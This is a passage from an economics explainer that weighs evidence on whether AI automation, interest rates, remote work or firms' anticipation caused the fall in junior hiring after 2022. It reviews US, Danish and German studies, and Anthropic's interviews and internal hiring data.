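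Rising interest rates could also explain the timing. By early November 2022, the Fed had raised its rate by 3.75 percentage points in less than eight months. Many companies set the next year's hiring budgets in autumn, so a delayed reaction to higher rates could look like a sudden cut in the first quarter of 2023. Tucker's test of interest rates doesn't rule this out because it covered only unexpected changes. Quarterly records can't separate a reaction to ChatGPT from a reaction to anything else that happened around the end of the year.

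Tucker also found signs that the fall began earlier. A triple-difference estimate compares the change among young workers with the change among older workers in the same industries, then compares that difference between more and less exposed industries. By this estimate, young people's employment, hiring and separations in exposed industries began to shift around the start of the pandemic. But the number of jobs young workers gained and the number of hires replacing people who had left both dropped suddenly when ChatGPT was released. Most likely, both an earlier trend and a new shock contributed.

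Tucker measured the AI exposure of industries, not occupations, so a security guard at a bank counts as exposed because banks employ many analysts. The most exposed fifth of industries also belong mostly to a few sectors, so a slump in finance or software would have lowered hires of both guards and analysts there. However, Tucker found that hires fell with AI exposure across most sectors.

### A later start within firms

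The Stanford economists used an event study with firm-time effects, which removed any change that affected all of a firm's young staff equally in a given month. The estimate therefore reflects cuts at a bank that sheds a tenth of its young analysts and keeps all its guards, but not at one that cuts all its young staff by a tenth.

With these controls, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed jobs fell significantly only from 2024, and that the decline had reached about 16% by October 2025. Without the controls, the decline is already visible in 2023. So the 2023 decline was mostly at firms that employed many people in exposed jobs and cut back generally. Firms started to treat their exposed and less exposed young staff very differently only later.

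A decline that began in 2024 fits automation much better than one that began in early 2023, because by 2024 companies had had time to adopt the tools and the tools had improved. A 2024 start also matches the household survey data from Anthropic's economists, in which the rates at which young people started exposed and unexposed jobs diverged that year.

The date is less certain than it seems, because an effect that grows steadily becomes statistically significant only some time after it begins. A decline that began in November 2022 and grew steadily to 16% by October 2025 would have grown by about 0.46 percentage points a month. If the standard error were 4 points (an invented figure), the decline would not be significant until it passed about 8 points, in the spring of 2024. Hires must also have fallen before employment did.

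Firm-time effects can also remove part of AI's effect. If AI halved junior hiring at a software company where nearly every beginner writes code, these controls would absorb most of the drop as if it came from general trouble at the firm.

The estimates have also become less stable. In the August 2026 revision by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the within-firm results still point to a decline in the two most exposed quintiles, but the precision of those estimates depends on which firms are in the sample.

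### The long swing since 2018

Firms with payroll records going back to 2018 show what the gap looked like before the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most and least exposed quintiles:

| | Gap relative to 2018–2019, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0 |
| Mid-2020 | +13 |
| November 2022 | about 0 |
| June 2026 | −17 |

The gap fell 30 points from its peak. The first 13 points only reversed the 2020 gain, and the other 17 took exposed occupations below where they had started.

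Exposed occupations had fallen back to their pre-boom level by late 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years. The economists reason that it should have stopped at that level if these occupations had only been coming down from a boom. This is a strong argument that the decline since 2022 is not just the end of pandemic over-hiring.

But the decline did not speed up after ChatGPT's release either. The gap fell by 13 points in the roughly 28 months before the release, or about 5.5 points a year, and by 17 points in the 43 months afterwards, or just under 5 a year. A straight-line extension of the earlier decline would have predicted all of the later one.

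Whether that line is the right comparison depends on why the gap rose in 2020. Lockdowns closed restaurants and shops while office staff worked from home, so the gap probably rose mainly because less exposed occupations lost so many jobs. Much of the decline to 2022 would then reflect waiters and shop assistants returning to work, and it should have ended once they were back. If so, something else must have caused the decline from about the time of ChatGPT's release, though not necessarily AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also list disrupted schooling and remote work among the lasting changes that could have hurt young workers.

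### Falling rates and faster AI

Changes in interest rates and AI since then help to distinguish between the explanations. The Fed began cutting rates in September 2024, but the shortfall of young workers in exposed occupations still grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

However, a single drop in hires in 2022 could explain part of this growth. If hires have stayed at the lower level since then, as the stable gap in job postings suggests, employment would still be adjusting four years later. If 30% of young workers leave each year, a shortfall of 15% in July 2025 would have grown to 17.6% by June 2026 without any further drop in hires. If half of them leave each year, it would have grown to 16.3%. The 2022 drop could therefore account for between a third and two-thirds of the latest increase, which makes the widening gap weaker evidence of a continuing cause.

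The same figures don't fit well with automation as the cause, because they show no sign that the shortfall grew faster after July 2025. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every three months, it grew more than tenfold between July 2025 and June 2026. Over that period the shortfall grew by about 0.36 points a month, compared with 0.47 points a month from November 2022 to July 2025. The figures are rounded, so this slowdown may not be real.

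Defenders of the automation explanation can answer that firms adopt AI tools much more slowly than laboratories improve them. They can also argue that AI took over from a fading interest-rate shock, so AI's contribution has grown even though the overall decline has not sped up. This would explain why the decline began earlier in job postings than within firms, but it requires the effect of the interest-rate shock to have faded about as fast as AI's effect grew.

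Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which enough people use AI at work for its effect on graduates to be detectable, though their figures for that summer show no clear effect. Across occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to the availability of remote work.

### AI agents and job postings

AI improved during this period, and AI agents also began to spread. An agent carries out a task in several steps, using other software as it goes, instead of only answering questions. An agent could replace more of a beginner's work than a chatbot can, so if automation caused the fall in hiring, the spread of agents should have reduced hiring further.

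Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, tested this with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Borri and colleagues counted tokens as agentic if the model's response ended with a request to use another piece of software, such as a database. The agentic share of tokens was between 8% and 9% from June to September 2025. On September 29, Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, which made agents considerably more capable. The share had risen to 21.5% by December and was 76.8% in September 2026.

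They did not observe which companies used agents. Instead they estimated each listed company's exposure from its share price:

weekly return = constant + agentic beta × growth in agentic tokens + market beta × market return + remainder

Both returns are net of the risk-free interest rate, and each estimate uses the latest 26 weeks. A company has a high agentic beta if its shares tend to do better than expected from the market's return in weeks when agent use grows quickly. Borri and colleagues estimated broad AI exposure in the same way, from growth in all tokens, spending and daily users.

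They then followed 34.8 million job postings from 1,784 companies. After controlling for industry and company characteristics, they found that a one-standard-deviation higher agentic beta predicted 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. Broad exposure predicted lower growth only over nine months, and it no longer did so when the regression included the agentic beta.

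To see what happened when agents improved, the economists fixed each company's beta just before the release of Claude Code 2.0. Until then, posting growth had not differed significantly between companies with higher and lower betas. Over the next six months, postings grew 4.7% less for each standard deviation of agentic exposure. The estimate that also controls for broad exposure amounts to about 82 fewer postings out of 2,006 for an average company.

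The decline was almost entirely in less senior jobs, as this estimate shows when broken down by type of posting:

| Type of posting | Change in posting growth over six months |
|---|---|
| Non-senior | −4.5%* |
| Senior | −0.4% |
| Up to five years of experience | −4.9%* |
| Six or more years of experience | +1.5% |

*Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.*

This is the best match so far between a change in AI and a change in demand for inexperienced workers. It can't explain how the decline began, because OpenRouter's records of agent use start in January 2025. It also fits poorly with the research on occupations. Borri and colleagues found that the usual occupational exposure scores, including those of Eloundou and colleagues, were poor predictors of changes in companies' job postings.

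An agentic beta measures what investors believe about a company, not what the company does. Traders may bid up a bank's shares because it already runs agents, because they expect it to, or because they expect it to need fewer staff for some other reason that coincides with the growth of agents. Borri and colleagues checked the betas against what companies later disclosed. A company with a beta one standard deviation higher was 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in its official filings over the next six months (the average was 5.5%) and 2.1 points more likely to mention deploying AI (the average was 26.9%). The betas are therefore only loosely connected to real use, and the regressions leave nearly all the differences in agent mentions between companies unexplained.

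The sign of the beta is evidence against the explanation that postings fell because agents were taking away companies' business. Postings fell at companies whose shares do well when agent use grows, as one would expect if investors thought agents would save those companies money. If agents had been taking away business, the fall should have come at companies whose shares do poorly when agent use grows.

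The timing of the decline in postings after September 2025 looks more like companies reacting to what they expected from AI than steadily replacing workers with it. The estimated effect on monthly postings was largest in January 2026, at −7.6%, and was about −5.4% in June. Between those months, agentic tokens on OpenRouter grew thirteenfold. If companies were cutting vacancies as agents took over the work, the effect should have grown with agent use. Companies would produce roughly the observed pattern if they decided in the fall of 2025 that agents would soon handle their routine work and reduced recruitment once. However, the monthly estimates are imprecise, and OpenRouter's own growth may exaggerate the increase in agent use.

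## Whether the fall is found at firms that use AI

If AI is doing beginners' work, junior hiring should have fallen at firms that use AI and held up at similar firms that don't. Firms waiting to see what AI can do could hire less whether or not they already use it. Higher interest rates, the end of the hiring boom and remote work should also reduce hiring at both kinds of firm.

The Stanford economists could not use ADP's anonymous payroll records to test whether the fall in hiring occurred at firms that use AI. Others have tested this in the United States and Denmark, with conflicting results.

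### Firms that advertise for AI integrators

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, revised May 2026) uses job advertisements to identify firms that have adopted AI. It covers 281,111 US firms, with résumés and almost 200 million advertisements from Revelio Labs. A search for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "prompt engineering" found 603,152 advertisements. A language model then picked out the 131,845 that sought an "integrator", someone to build generative AI into the firm's work. The study counts a firm as an adopter if it had posted at least one of these by March 2025.

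Only 10,433 firms, or 3.7%, qualify as adopters, but they are large and account for 16% of the jobs in the sample. To check whether the advertisements reflect actual use of AI, Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at how employees describe their jobs on LinkedIn. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of descriptions mentioning generative AI rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopters and 0.7 points at other firms.

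Junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at adopters in the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had for years. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm, and removing anything that had affected juniors across a whole industry, also gave an estimate of about 9%. At adopters, junior employment fell by about 7% more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, and senior employment showed no such fall.

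The cause was slower hiring. The average adopter hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than it would have if its hiring had changed in line with other firms'. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this a cut of about 80%, but they divide by the average for all firms, which is about 5 junior hires a quarter. Adopters are much larger and hire about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so 4 fewer is a cut of about 25%.

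Even that may be too high, because the estimate compares numbers of hires, not percentages. If every firm cut junior hiring by 10%, the average adopter would hire 1.5 fewer juniors a quarter and the average non-adopter 0.4 fewer, a gap of 1.1 even if AI had no effect. The employment estimates are in percentages, so they don't have this problem.

### A fall that began before most firms adopted

Before 2023, about 30 firms a month posted their first integrator advertisement. At that rate, about 500 of the 10,433 adopters had done so by the end of 2022. So about 19 in 20 adopters had not yet advertised for anyone to install AI when junior employment at these firms started to fall.

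Hosseini and Lichtinger accept that this is surprisingly early for automation. They suggest that ChatGPT led firms to expect AI to take over some jobs soon, and to stop hiring for them. Mentions of AI in companies' earnings calls began rising in late 2022 and had tripled by the second quarter of 2023. This explanation is the anticipation form of deferral, and Hosseini and Lichtinger say their data can't test it directly. They add that if firms overestimated what AI would soon do, the fall may be temporary.

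A second analysis gives more support to the automation explanation. It lines up firms by the date of their first integrator advertisement. Junior employment at these firms does not differ significantly from that at other firms in the two years before that date, begins to fall about two quarters after it, and is 8% lower after eight quarters. But the records end in early 2025, so the 8% figure covers only firms that had advertised by early 2023, a small group of unusually early adopters.

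The two analyses are hard to reconcile. If firms that first advertised in 2024 had been cutting junior jobs since early 2023, the second analysis should show a fall before the advertisements appeared. Either the early fall came mostly from the earliest adopters, or one of the methods is missing something.

The content of job advertisements also gives some support to the automation explanation. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched 355,013 advertisements from 1,000 firms to the tasks in O\*NET. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for juniors, relative to other firms', but not in their advertisements for seniors. This result is only marginally significant. A firm that was only waiting for AI would post fewer junior jobs, but it would still need people to do tasks such as drafting, so it would have less reason to remove those tasks from the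 jobs it did post.

### Would these firms have cut junior jobs anyway?

Adopters are larger than other firms, averaging 546 employees compared with 108. About 24% of adopters are in the information sector, compared with 6% of other firms, and 47% of adopters' junior employees work in highly exposed occupations, compared with 22% at other firms. Any shock to large technology and consulting firms would therefore mainly affect adopters.

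Hosseini and Lichtinger checked whether AI adopters are especially sensitive to interest rates. Between 2015 and 2021, junior employment at adopters did not fall more than at other firms after unexpected rate increases. Like the Census Bureau's test on hiring records, this test covers only unexpected increases, and it predates the steep increases of 2022 and 2023. They also argue that if adopters were correcting for over-hiring, their junior jobs should first have boomed relative to those at other firms, and they found no such boom.

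Remote work is harder to rule out. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm removes the effect of shocks that hit both equally, but remote work is supposed to hurt juniors in particular. Many adopters may also have offered remote work, and Lambert and Schindler found a larger fall in the junior share of hires at firms that did. Hosseini and Lichtinger's main regressions don't control for remote work. Both pairs used Revelio's data, so either could include advertisements for integrators and offers of remote work in the same regression.

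### Danish workplaces that encourage AI

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked workers about AI instead of inferring its use from advertisements. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of jobs and pay through December 2024.

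About 43% of employers encouraged staff to use AI chatbots. Where employers offered only encouragement, 18% of workers used a chatbot daily, compared with 7% where employers offered no encouragement, training or chatbot of their own. A firm's age, size, productivity and other observable characteristics explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within occupations. Otherwise similar employers therefore made different choices, which makes this comparison fairer than the American one.

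Young people's employment fell in Denmark too. The early-career share of jobs was about 8%, and it dropped by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged AI than at those that didn't. The estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a point. Even if every encouraging workplace had lost that much, the effect on the overall share would be

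0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points

This is less than a quarter of the fall. A 9% drop in junior employment, like the one at American adopters, would have lowered an 8% share by about 0.7 points, so the Danish study should have detected it. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no difference in total hours, hires or departures, even at workplaces that encouraged AI use, provided training and had their own chatbot.

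They think employers absorbed the time AI saved by reorganizing work. About 85% of chatbot users said they spent that time on other tasks. Some had new tasks, such as checking what AI had written or fitting it into the office's procedures. A department in this position gets more done without needing fewer people.

The limit of 0.14 points applies only to the effect of encouragement. Many workers used chatbots without encouragement, so AI could have reduced junior hiring at both kinds of workplace. If AI's effect is proportional to the share of workers who use it daily, a difference of a third of a point between workplaces with 18% and 7% daily use would imply a loss of 0.54 points at the first and 0.21 at the second. The average loss would be about 0.35 points, more than half of the total fall. This is an upper limit, and the best estimate is still close to zero, but the Danish data allow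 for a larger effect from automation than the 0.14-point limit suggests.

The survey could also miss the most extreme cases. It sampled people who held these jobs in June 2024, so it could not include a customer service department that had already replaced all its staff.

### Total job postings, and who counts as a user

In *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Federal Reserve Board economists Liu and Webber (2026) combined Lightcast's job advertisements with the Census Bureau's survey of AI use. They also found that total postings had not fallen at the firms and industries with higher adoption. They conclude that AI did not contribute even modestly to the general slowdown in postings after the pandemic recovery.

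This conflicts with Hosseini and Lichtinger's finding that total postings fell at adopters from early 2023, but much less with their finding about juniors. If a bank replaces ten advertisements for junior analysts with ten for experienced ones, its total doesn't change. Liu and Webber note that firms could have offset large losses in some occupations by advertising for others. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas's *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (2026), which does look at occupations, reports that generative AI has reduced demand in Texas for those with more tasks that AI can automate.

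The studies may also disagree because they count different firms as users. Only 3.7% of firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample had advertised for an integrator. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms told the Census Bureau at the end of 2025 that they used AI. In another survey, about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Two-thirds of the Texas firms that the Dallas Fed surveyed in May 2026 said they used AI.

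Job advertisements don't reliably show which firms use AI day to day, because a firm can buy chatbot subscriptions for its staff without hiring a specialist. Suppose AI reduces junior employment by 10% at every firm that uses it, and an economist compares the 3.7% of firms that advertised for integrators to all the others.

| Firms that really use AI | Users among the "non-adopters" | Measured fall at adopters |
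|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 0% | 10% |
| 18% | 15% | 8.5% |
| 67% | 66% | 3.4% |

Mistakes of this kind make AI's effect look smaller than it is. They could help explain why some studies find no effect, but not why Hosseini and Lichtinger found a 9% fall.

### Freelancers and AI subscriptions

Freelance hiring can help distinguish automation from deferral. A firm can hire a freelancer for a week, so it loses nothing if AI can do the same work next year. A firm that is waiting on AI therefore has no reason to use fewer freelancers, and may use more.

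Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied payments by businesses that manage their spending through the software company Ramp, where Stevens works. From late 2021 to the third quarter of 2025, the share of their spending that went to online freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66% to 0.14%. The share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

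Stevens then compared businesses by how much they had relied on freelancers before ChatGPT. Relative to the least reliant businesses, the most reliant ones increased their AI spending by $0.03 for every $1 they cut from freelance spending. In the next most reliant group, the figure was $0.30. If these figures measure the cost of replacing freelancers, AI did the work for 3% to 30% of what the freelancers charged.

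That reading assumes AI caused the whole cut in freelance spending. But the most reliant businesses were already spending less in early 2022 than in late 2021, before ChatGPT's release. A business that spends unusually heavily on freelancers in one quarter may also have a large project that will soon end. Suppose its freelance spending falls by $100,000, $90,000 of it because a project ended, and its AI spending rises by $3,000. It then spends $0.03 more on AI for every $1 less on freelancers. But AI replaced only $10,000 of work, so the true figure is $0.30. Stevens also leaves out spending on AI from other companies, such as Google and Microsoft, and the cost of staff to run the new systems.

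The $0.03 is therefore a weak estimate of what it costs to replace a person with AI. The fall in freelance spending is more informative, and it doesn't suggest that these businesses were filling gaps with temporary workers while they waited to see what AI could do.

### Automation at firms that are growing

A firm can automate junior work without employing fewer juniors if automation helps it grow. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model of adoption, which holds a firm's output fixed, has three parts:

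change in junior work = − tasks AI takes over − time saved on remaining tasks + tasks that move from seniors to juniors

The second term can have the opposite effect if firms can easily substitute one task for another. Suppose an insurer's juniors work 1,000 hours a week. AI takes over tasks that used to fill 200 of those hours and cuts the time needed for the other 800 by a tenth, saving another 80. With AI's help, juniors also take on 50 hours of work that seniors used to do, so the insurer now needs 770 hours of junior work. But if lower costs let it cut prices and sell 30% more policies, it needs about 1,000 again. An economist who compared this insurer with others would find no fall in junior jobs, even though AI was doing a good deal of junior work.

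Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that growth of this kind largely offset the jobs that AI displaced between 2010 and 2023, a period mostly before generative AI. They used résumés to find out what each firm's AI specialists were building, then compared those applications with the tasks of the firm's other workers.

The change in an occupation's share of a firm's employment depended on how exposure to AI was spread across its tasks. Where average exposure was one standard deviation higher, the share fell by about 14%. But with the average held constant, the share rose by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in how much exposure varied between tasks. An accountant whose expense reports AI can complete can spend the time saved on work AI can't do, while a customer service agent whose tasks are all partly exposed has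 no unexposed tasks to move to.

An occupation's share of a firm's jobs can fall without the number of those jobs falling, if the firm is growing. If the share falls by 14% while the firm's total employment grows by 16%, the number of people in the occupation stays about the same (0.86 × 1.16 ≈ 1). Firms that used more AI did grow faster, and Hampole and colleagues estimate that the share of total employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose slightly.

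Growing firms may also be more likely to adopt AI. To allow for this, Hampole and colleagues used the networks through which firms recruit. If a firm often hires from a company that builds up a large AI staff, it is likely to hire some of those specialists. Its use of AI then rises for a reason that has little to do with its own prospects. The results could still be misleading if firms that recruit from each other tend to boom at the same time, but the method accounts for the choice to adopt AI more directly than the studies of generative AI do.

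These results don't separate juniors from seniors, and earlier kinds of AI did different work. They show that firms adopting AI can automate considerable work while their employment stays the same. They help less to explain the Danish result, because growth would have raised total hours at workplaces that encouraged AI, and Humlum and Vestergaard found no difference larger than 2%.

### What happens at firms that don't use AI

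Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't shows only the difference between them, so it misses any effect on both, which economists call the missing intercept. The invented figures below show junior employment at two equal-sized groups of firms, each starting at 100.

| What happens | Users | Non-users | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does a tenth of junior work at firms that use it | 90 | 100 | −10 | 95 |
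| The same, but users also take 5% of non-users' business | 94.5 | 95 | −0.5 | 94.75 |
| Every firm cuts juniors by a tenth because of what AI may do | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Only firms that also use AI cut juniors by a tenth because of what it may do | 90 | 100 | −10 | 95 |

In the second row, automation is the only cause, but the gap almost disappears because non-users lose customers and need fewer juniors. In the fourth row, AI does no junior work, yet the result is the same as in the first. The fourth row is a realistic possibility because managers who expect the most from AI are probably also the first to buy it.

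Humlum and Vestergaard argue that effects on non-users in Denmark were small. The 11 exposed occupations kept a stable 20% of total hours worked, and 99.5% of workers who didn't use chatbots said that AI had not affected their earnings. This is good evidence that users' gains did not lead to job losses among established workers elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because the survey did not reach graduates who had not found work. It also doesn't rule out hiring freezes at firms that expected to use AI later. Humlum and Vestergaard name such freezes, along with changes in the wider economy, as possible causes of the Danish fall.

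### How the results affect each explanation

The firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger identified are too few to account for most of the national fall, even if AI caused all of their losses. From the averages they report, adopters employ roughly an eighth of the juniors in the sample, so a 9% fall at those firms would lower junior employment overall by about 1%. If every lost job had been in a highly exposed occupation, junior employment in those occupations would be about 4% lower. In the ADP payroll data, the shortfall among young workers was 15% by July 2025. Age and seniority are different measures, and ADP's sample leans toward large firms, but the gap between 4% and 15% is wide. Automation could be the main cause only if many firms that never advertised for an integrator made similar cuts.

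That is possible, since most firms that use AI have probably never posted such an advertisement. But in that case, Danish workplaces with heavy AI use should have differed somewhat from those with light use, and they did not. Automation therefore looks like a plausible cause of some junior job losses at the firms most committed to AI, and perhaps among freelancers, but not of most of the fall by the end of 2024. The evidence that firms cut entry-level coding jobs after adopting GitHub Copilot fits this narrower explanation.

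If firms are putting off hiring while they wait on AI, that can explain why junior employment fell at American firms that adopted AI before most of them had advertised for AI staff, and why it fell at Danish workplaces whether or not they encouraged AI use. But the Danish result is only weak support, because interest rates or remote work could also have reduced hiring at both kinds of workplace. Firms also seem to have less reason to wait in Denmark, where hiring and dismissing people costs little, as in the United States. And when researchers raised German tax advisers' estimates of what machines could do, the advisers did not plan to hire fewer people.

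The American results make it harder to attribute the whole fall to interest rates or over-hiring, because junior jobs at firms that adopted AI fell relative to junior jobs at other firms in the same industry. Remote work could still explain part of that gap.

The Danish records end in December 2024 and the American résumé data in early 2025, when most firms were using chatbots rather than agents. Employers may find it harder to fill the time that agents save with other tasks for staff, so the Danish result may not hold for 2026.

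## What employers say about why they hire less

Payroll records and job advertisements can show that a firm has stopped hiring juniors, but only its managers know why, and their answers depend on how the question is worded. One manager may have software that already writes a junior's reports, another may expect not to need analysts by 2028, and a third may be waiting for the next AI models. All three would say yes if an interviewer asked only whether AI had reduced their hiring.

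### Interviews with companies that use Claude

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews with people at 58 US companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but less hiring. Two-thirds of the companies, or about 39, said they were hiring less because of AI, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Only two had dismissed people whose jobs they had automated, and another five had dismissed employees who refused to work with AI.

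Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that about a third of the reductions in hiring came from leaving posts empty after people resigned. Most came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. Ten companies were hiring more because of AI, mainly to roll out the tools.

Managers can truthfully say that they hire less because of AI even when their company's workforce is growing. Suppose a company grows from 200 employees to 220, but would have needed 240 without AI. The difference of 20 jobs depends on the managers' estimate of what they would have needed, which nobody can check. Six startups gave such an estimate, and on average they thought they would need four times their present staff without AI. But a company that has used AI since its founding has never done the work without it, and might not have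 had the money to pay four times as many people.

### Work that AI had already taken over

In some of the interviews, AI was clearly doing the work before the company cut hiring. One company decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query its data themselves. The head of engineering at a health-management company said buying AI capacity had let the company expand without hiring as many people.

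Nine companies had cut back on contractors for work such as software development, customer service and legal services. A financial company let go of more than 100 overseas data and software contractors. An executive at another company said it dropped its overseas design firm because AI did the work faster, better and more cheaply. These are the best examples of automation in the study, since a firm that was only waiting on AI would have little reason to drop its contractors. But replacing a designer abroad with AI doesn't change American payroll records, so these cases can't explain why US firms hire fewer beginners.

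AI also took over many small tasks without replacing anyone. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) reports that interviewees described about 100 pieces of software that people had built with AI, and that 80% of them automated tasks staff used to do by hand, such as updating spreadsheets and drafting meeting notes. At a construction company, project managers used to phone each site every morning and write a daily report for clients. An AI agent now does this, and the managers spend the time talking to clients about more important matters. A company might give this kind of work to a beginner, but here project managers had been doing it, and the company kept them.

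Huxiu reports that, among the uses of AI for which interviewees named a benefit, 55% raised output or improved products and 19% cut costs. This fits the Danish finding that workers mostly spent the time they saved on other tasks. It also makes the reduced hiring harder to interpret, because a company that uses AI to do more may need just as many people as before.

### Gains that managers were counting on

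One company introduced an AI tool that checks documents against its approval rules. Managers hoped it would double each reviewer's output and cut the next year's hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. Some reviewers could soon finish a document in two minutes, but others still took more than ten. Managers struggled to persuade reviewers to handle twice as many documents for the same pay, and considered offering gift cards. Neely says the company had achieved the 90% reduction, while Huxiu describes it as a goal. Both could be right, since a company can cut its hiring plan before its staff work faster.

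A moderate gain in productivity can eliminate most of a company's planned hiring. In the invented example below, a company has 100 reviewers, 20 of them leave during the year, and the number of documents to review grows by 30%.

| Gain in output per reviewer | Reviewers needed | New hires needed | Cut in hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 50 | – |
| 10% | 118 | 38 | 24% |
| 30% | 100 | 20 | 60% |
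| 55% | 84 | 4 | 92% |
| 100% | 65 | 0 | 100% |

If managers expect a 55% gain and get 10%, they will hire 4 people when they need 38. They then have to hire the other 34 late, pay for overtime or let documents pile up. Of the 46 hires they cut, 12 would be due to automation, because AI really made them unnecessary, and 34 to anticipation. An economist with only payroll records would see a 92% drop in hiring and could easily conclude that AI had taken over most of the work.

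Huxiu, Neely and Faisal describe no case in which a manager held back on hiring to see what AI would do next. This is weak evidence about how common such waiting is, because all 58 companies had already bought Claude, and a company waiting to learn whether AI was worth using would be less likely to have done so.

### What a vendor can learn from its customers

As Faisal notes, the researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy. The companies ranged from AI startups to century-old manufacturers, law firms and trucking companies, but all were customers of the company asking the questions. The sample left out companies that had tried Claude and given it up, or had never wanted it. It also had no comparison group of similar companies without AI, whose hiring might have slowed just as much.

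The two-thirds figure therefore can't be applied to American business as a whole. At the end of 2025, 18% of US firms reported using AI. Even if two-thirds of them were hiring less because of it, that would be only 12% of all firms, though they would account for a larger share of jobs because big companies use AI more.

Anthropic also has an interest in the answers, because it benefits from a study that finds its customers produce more with Claude and lay off few people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that outside researchers raised similar doubts in the *Guardian*, where they questioned the company's motives and framing in an October report on its own workforce. The newspaper also noted that Anthropic might soon list its shares. In the economists' favor, Massenkoff and McCrory had earlier published their finding that AI had no detectable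 effect on unemployment, which did not help Anthropic promote Claude as powerful.

A manager who explains which task AI took over and which vacancy the company then left empty still gives good evidence that automation happens. But the interviews are much weaker evidence of how often it happens.

### Anthropic's own hiring

The most detailed account of a single employer is the October report *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It found that the company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff as AI agents took on more work. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked.

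Junior employees made up 27% of technical hires in early 2025 and 9% in 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of Anthropic's internal employment report. Advertisements for junior posts fell most noticeably after December 2025. In January, teams that used Claude heavily began to question how many juniors they needed, because Claude could do more and more of the juniors' routine coding and debugging. By April, engineering and research teams were systematically giving junior posts lower priority. AI took over work before hiring changed, as the automation explanation requires.

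But a smaller junior share doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior hires. Anthropic tripled in size in a year. If a company goes from 100 technical hires a year to 300, and the junior share falls from 27% to 9%, it hires 27 juniors in both years. A fast-growing, well-known company can also attract many experienced applicants, and might have hired more of them anyway.

In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Those shares are high for an effect that barely existed two years earlier. But most managers did not report hiring fewer people because of AI, even at one of the companies most committed to it, so it seems unlikely that AI had already replaced most junior hires at ordinary firms by 2024.

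### What German managers expect

For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, a larger survey with no AI vendor behind it, the economists Vincent Rost and Fabian Stephany surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software companies, media agencies and tax consultants. The questionnaires went to chief executives, and about one firm in eight replied, mostly between June and August 2026.

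Among firms that hire beginners, 63% expected AI to have no effect on how many they would hire over the next two years, 31.3% expected to hire fewer, and 5.5% expected to hire more. The outlook for experienced workers was only somewhat better, with 24.9% of firms expecting to hire fewer and 10.1% expecting to hire more. Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would want more experienced staff to supervise AI, but they found the opposite.

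Large firms were the most likely to expect to hire fewer beginners. In the information economy, 43% of firms with at least 100 employees expected this. Because large firms employ more people, the firms that expect cuts probably account for a larger share of jobs than of firms. But managers gave only a direction and a rough strength, such as "slightly decrease", so nobody can calculate the number of lost jobs from their answers.

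Far fewer managers said they already use AI instead of hiring beginners. Rost and Stephany asked managers how likely they would be to do this if they needed more capacity for work that beginners usually do. One of the possible answers was "We already do this". For standardized work, such as maintaining data or answering routine customer questions, 7.6% chose that answer. For work that required judgment and knowledge of the context, 4.8% did. The questions differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the 31.3%, but they suggest that many more firms expect AI to reduce their hiring than have already used it in place of a beginner.

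The economists randomly assigned managers to read about either standardized or complex work. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), managers who read about standardized work averaged 3.2, and those who read about complex work averaged about half a point lower. So managers distinguished between tasks that AI does well and tasks it does less well, as they would if they were weighing a real substitution, and were not just expressing a general feeling that AI makes juniors unnecessary.

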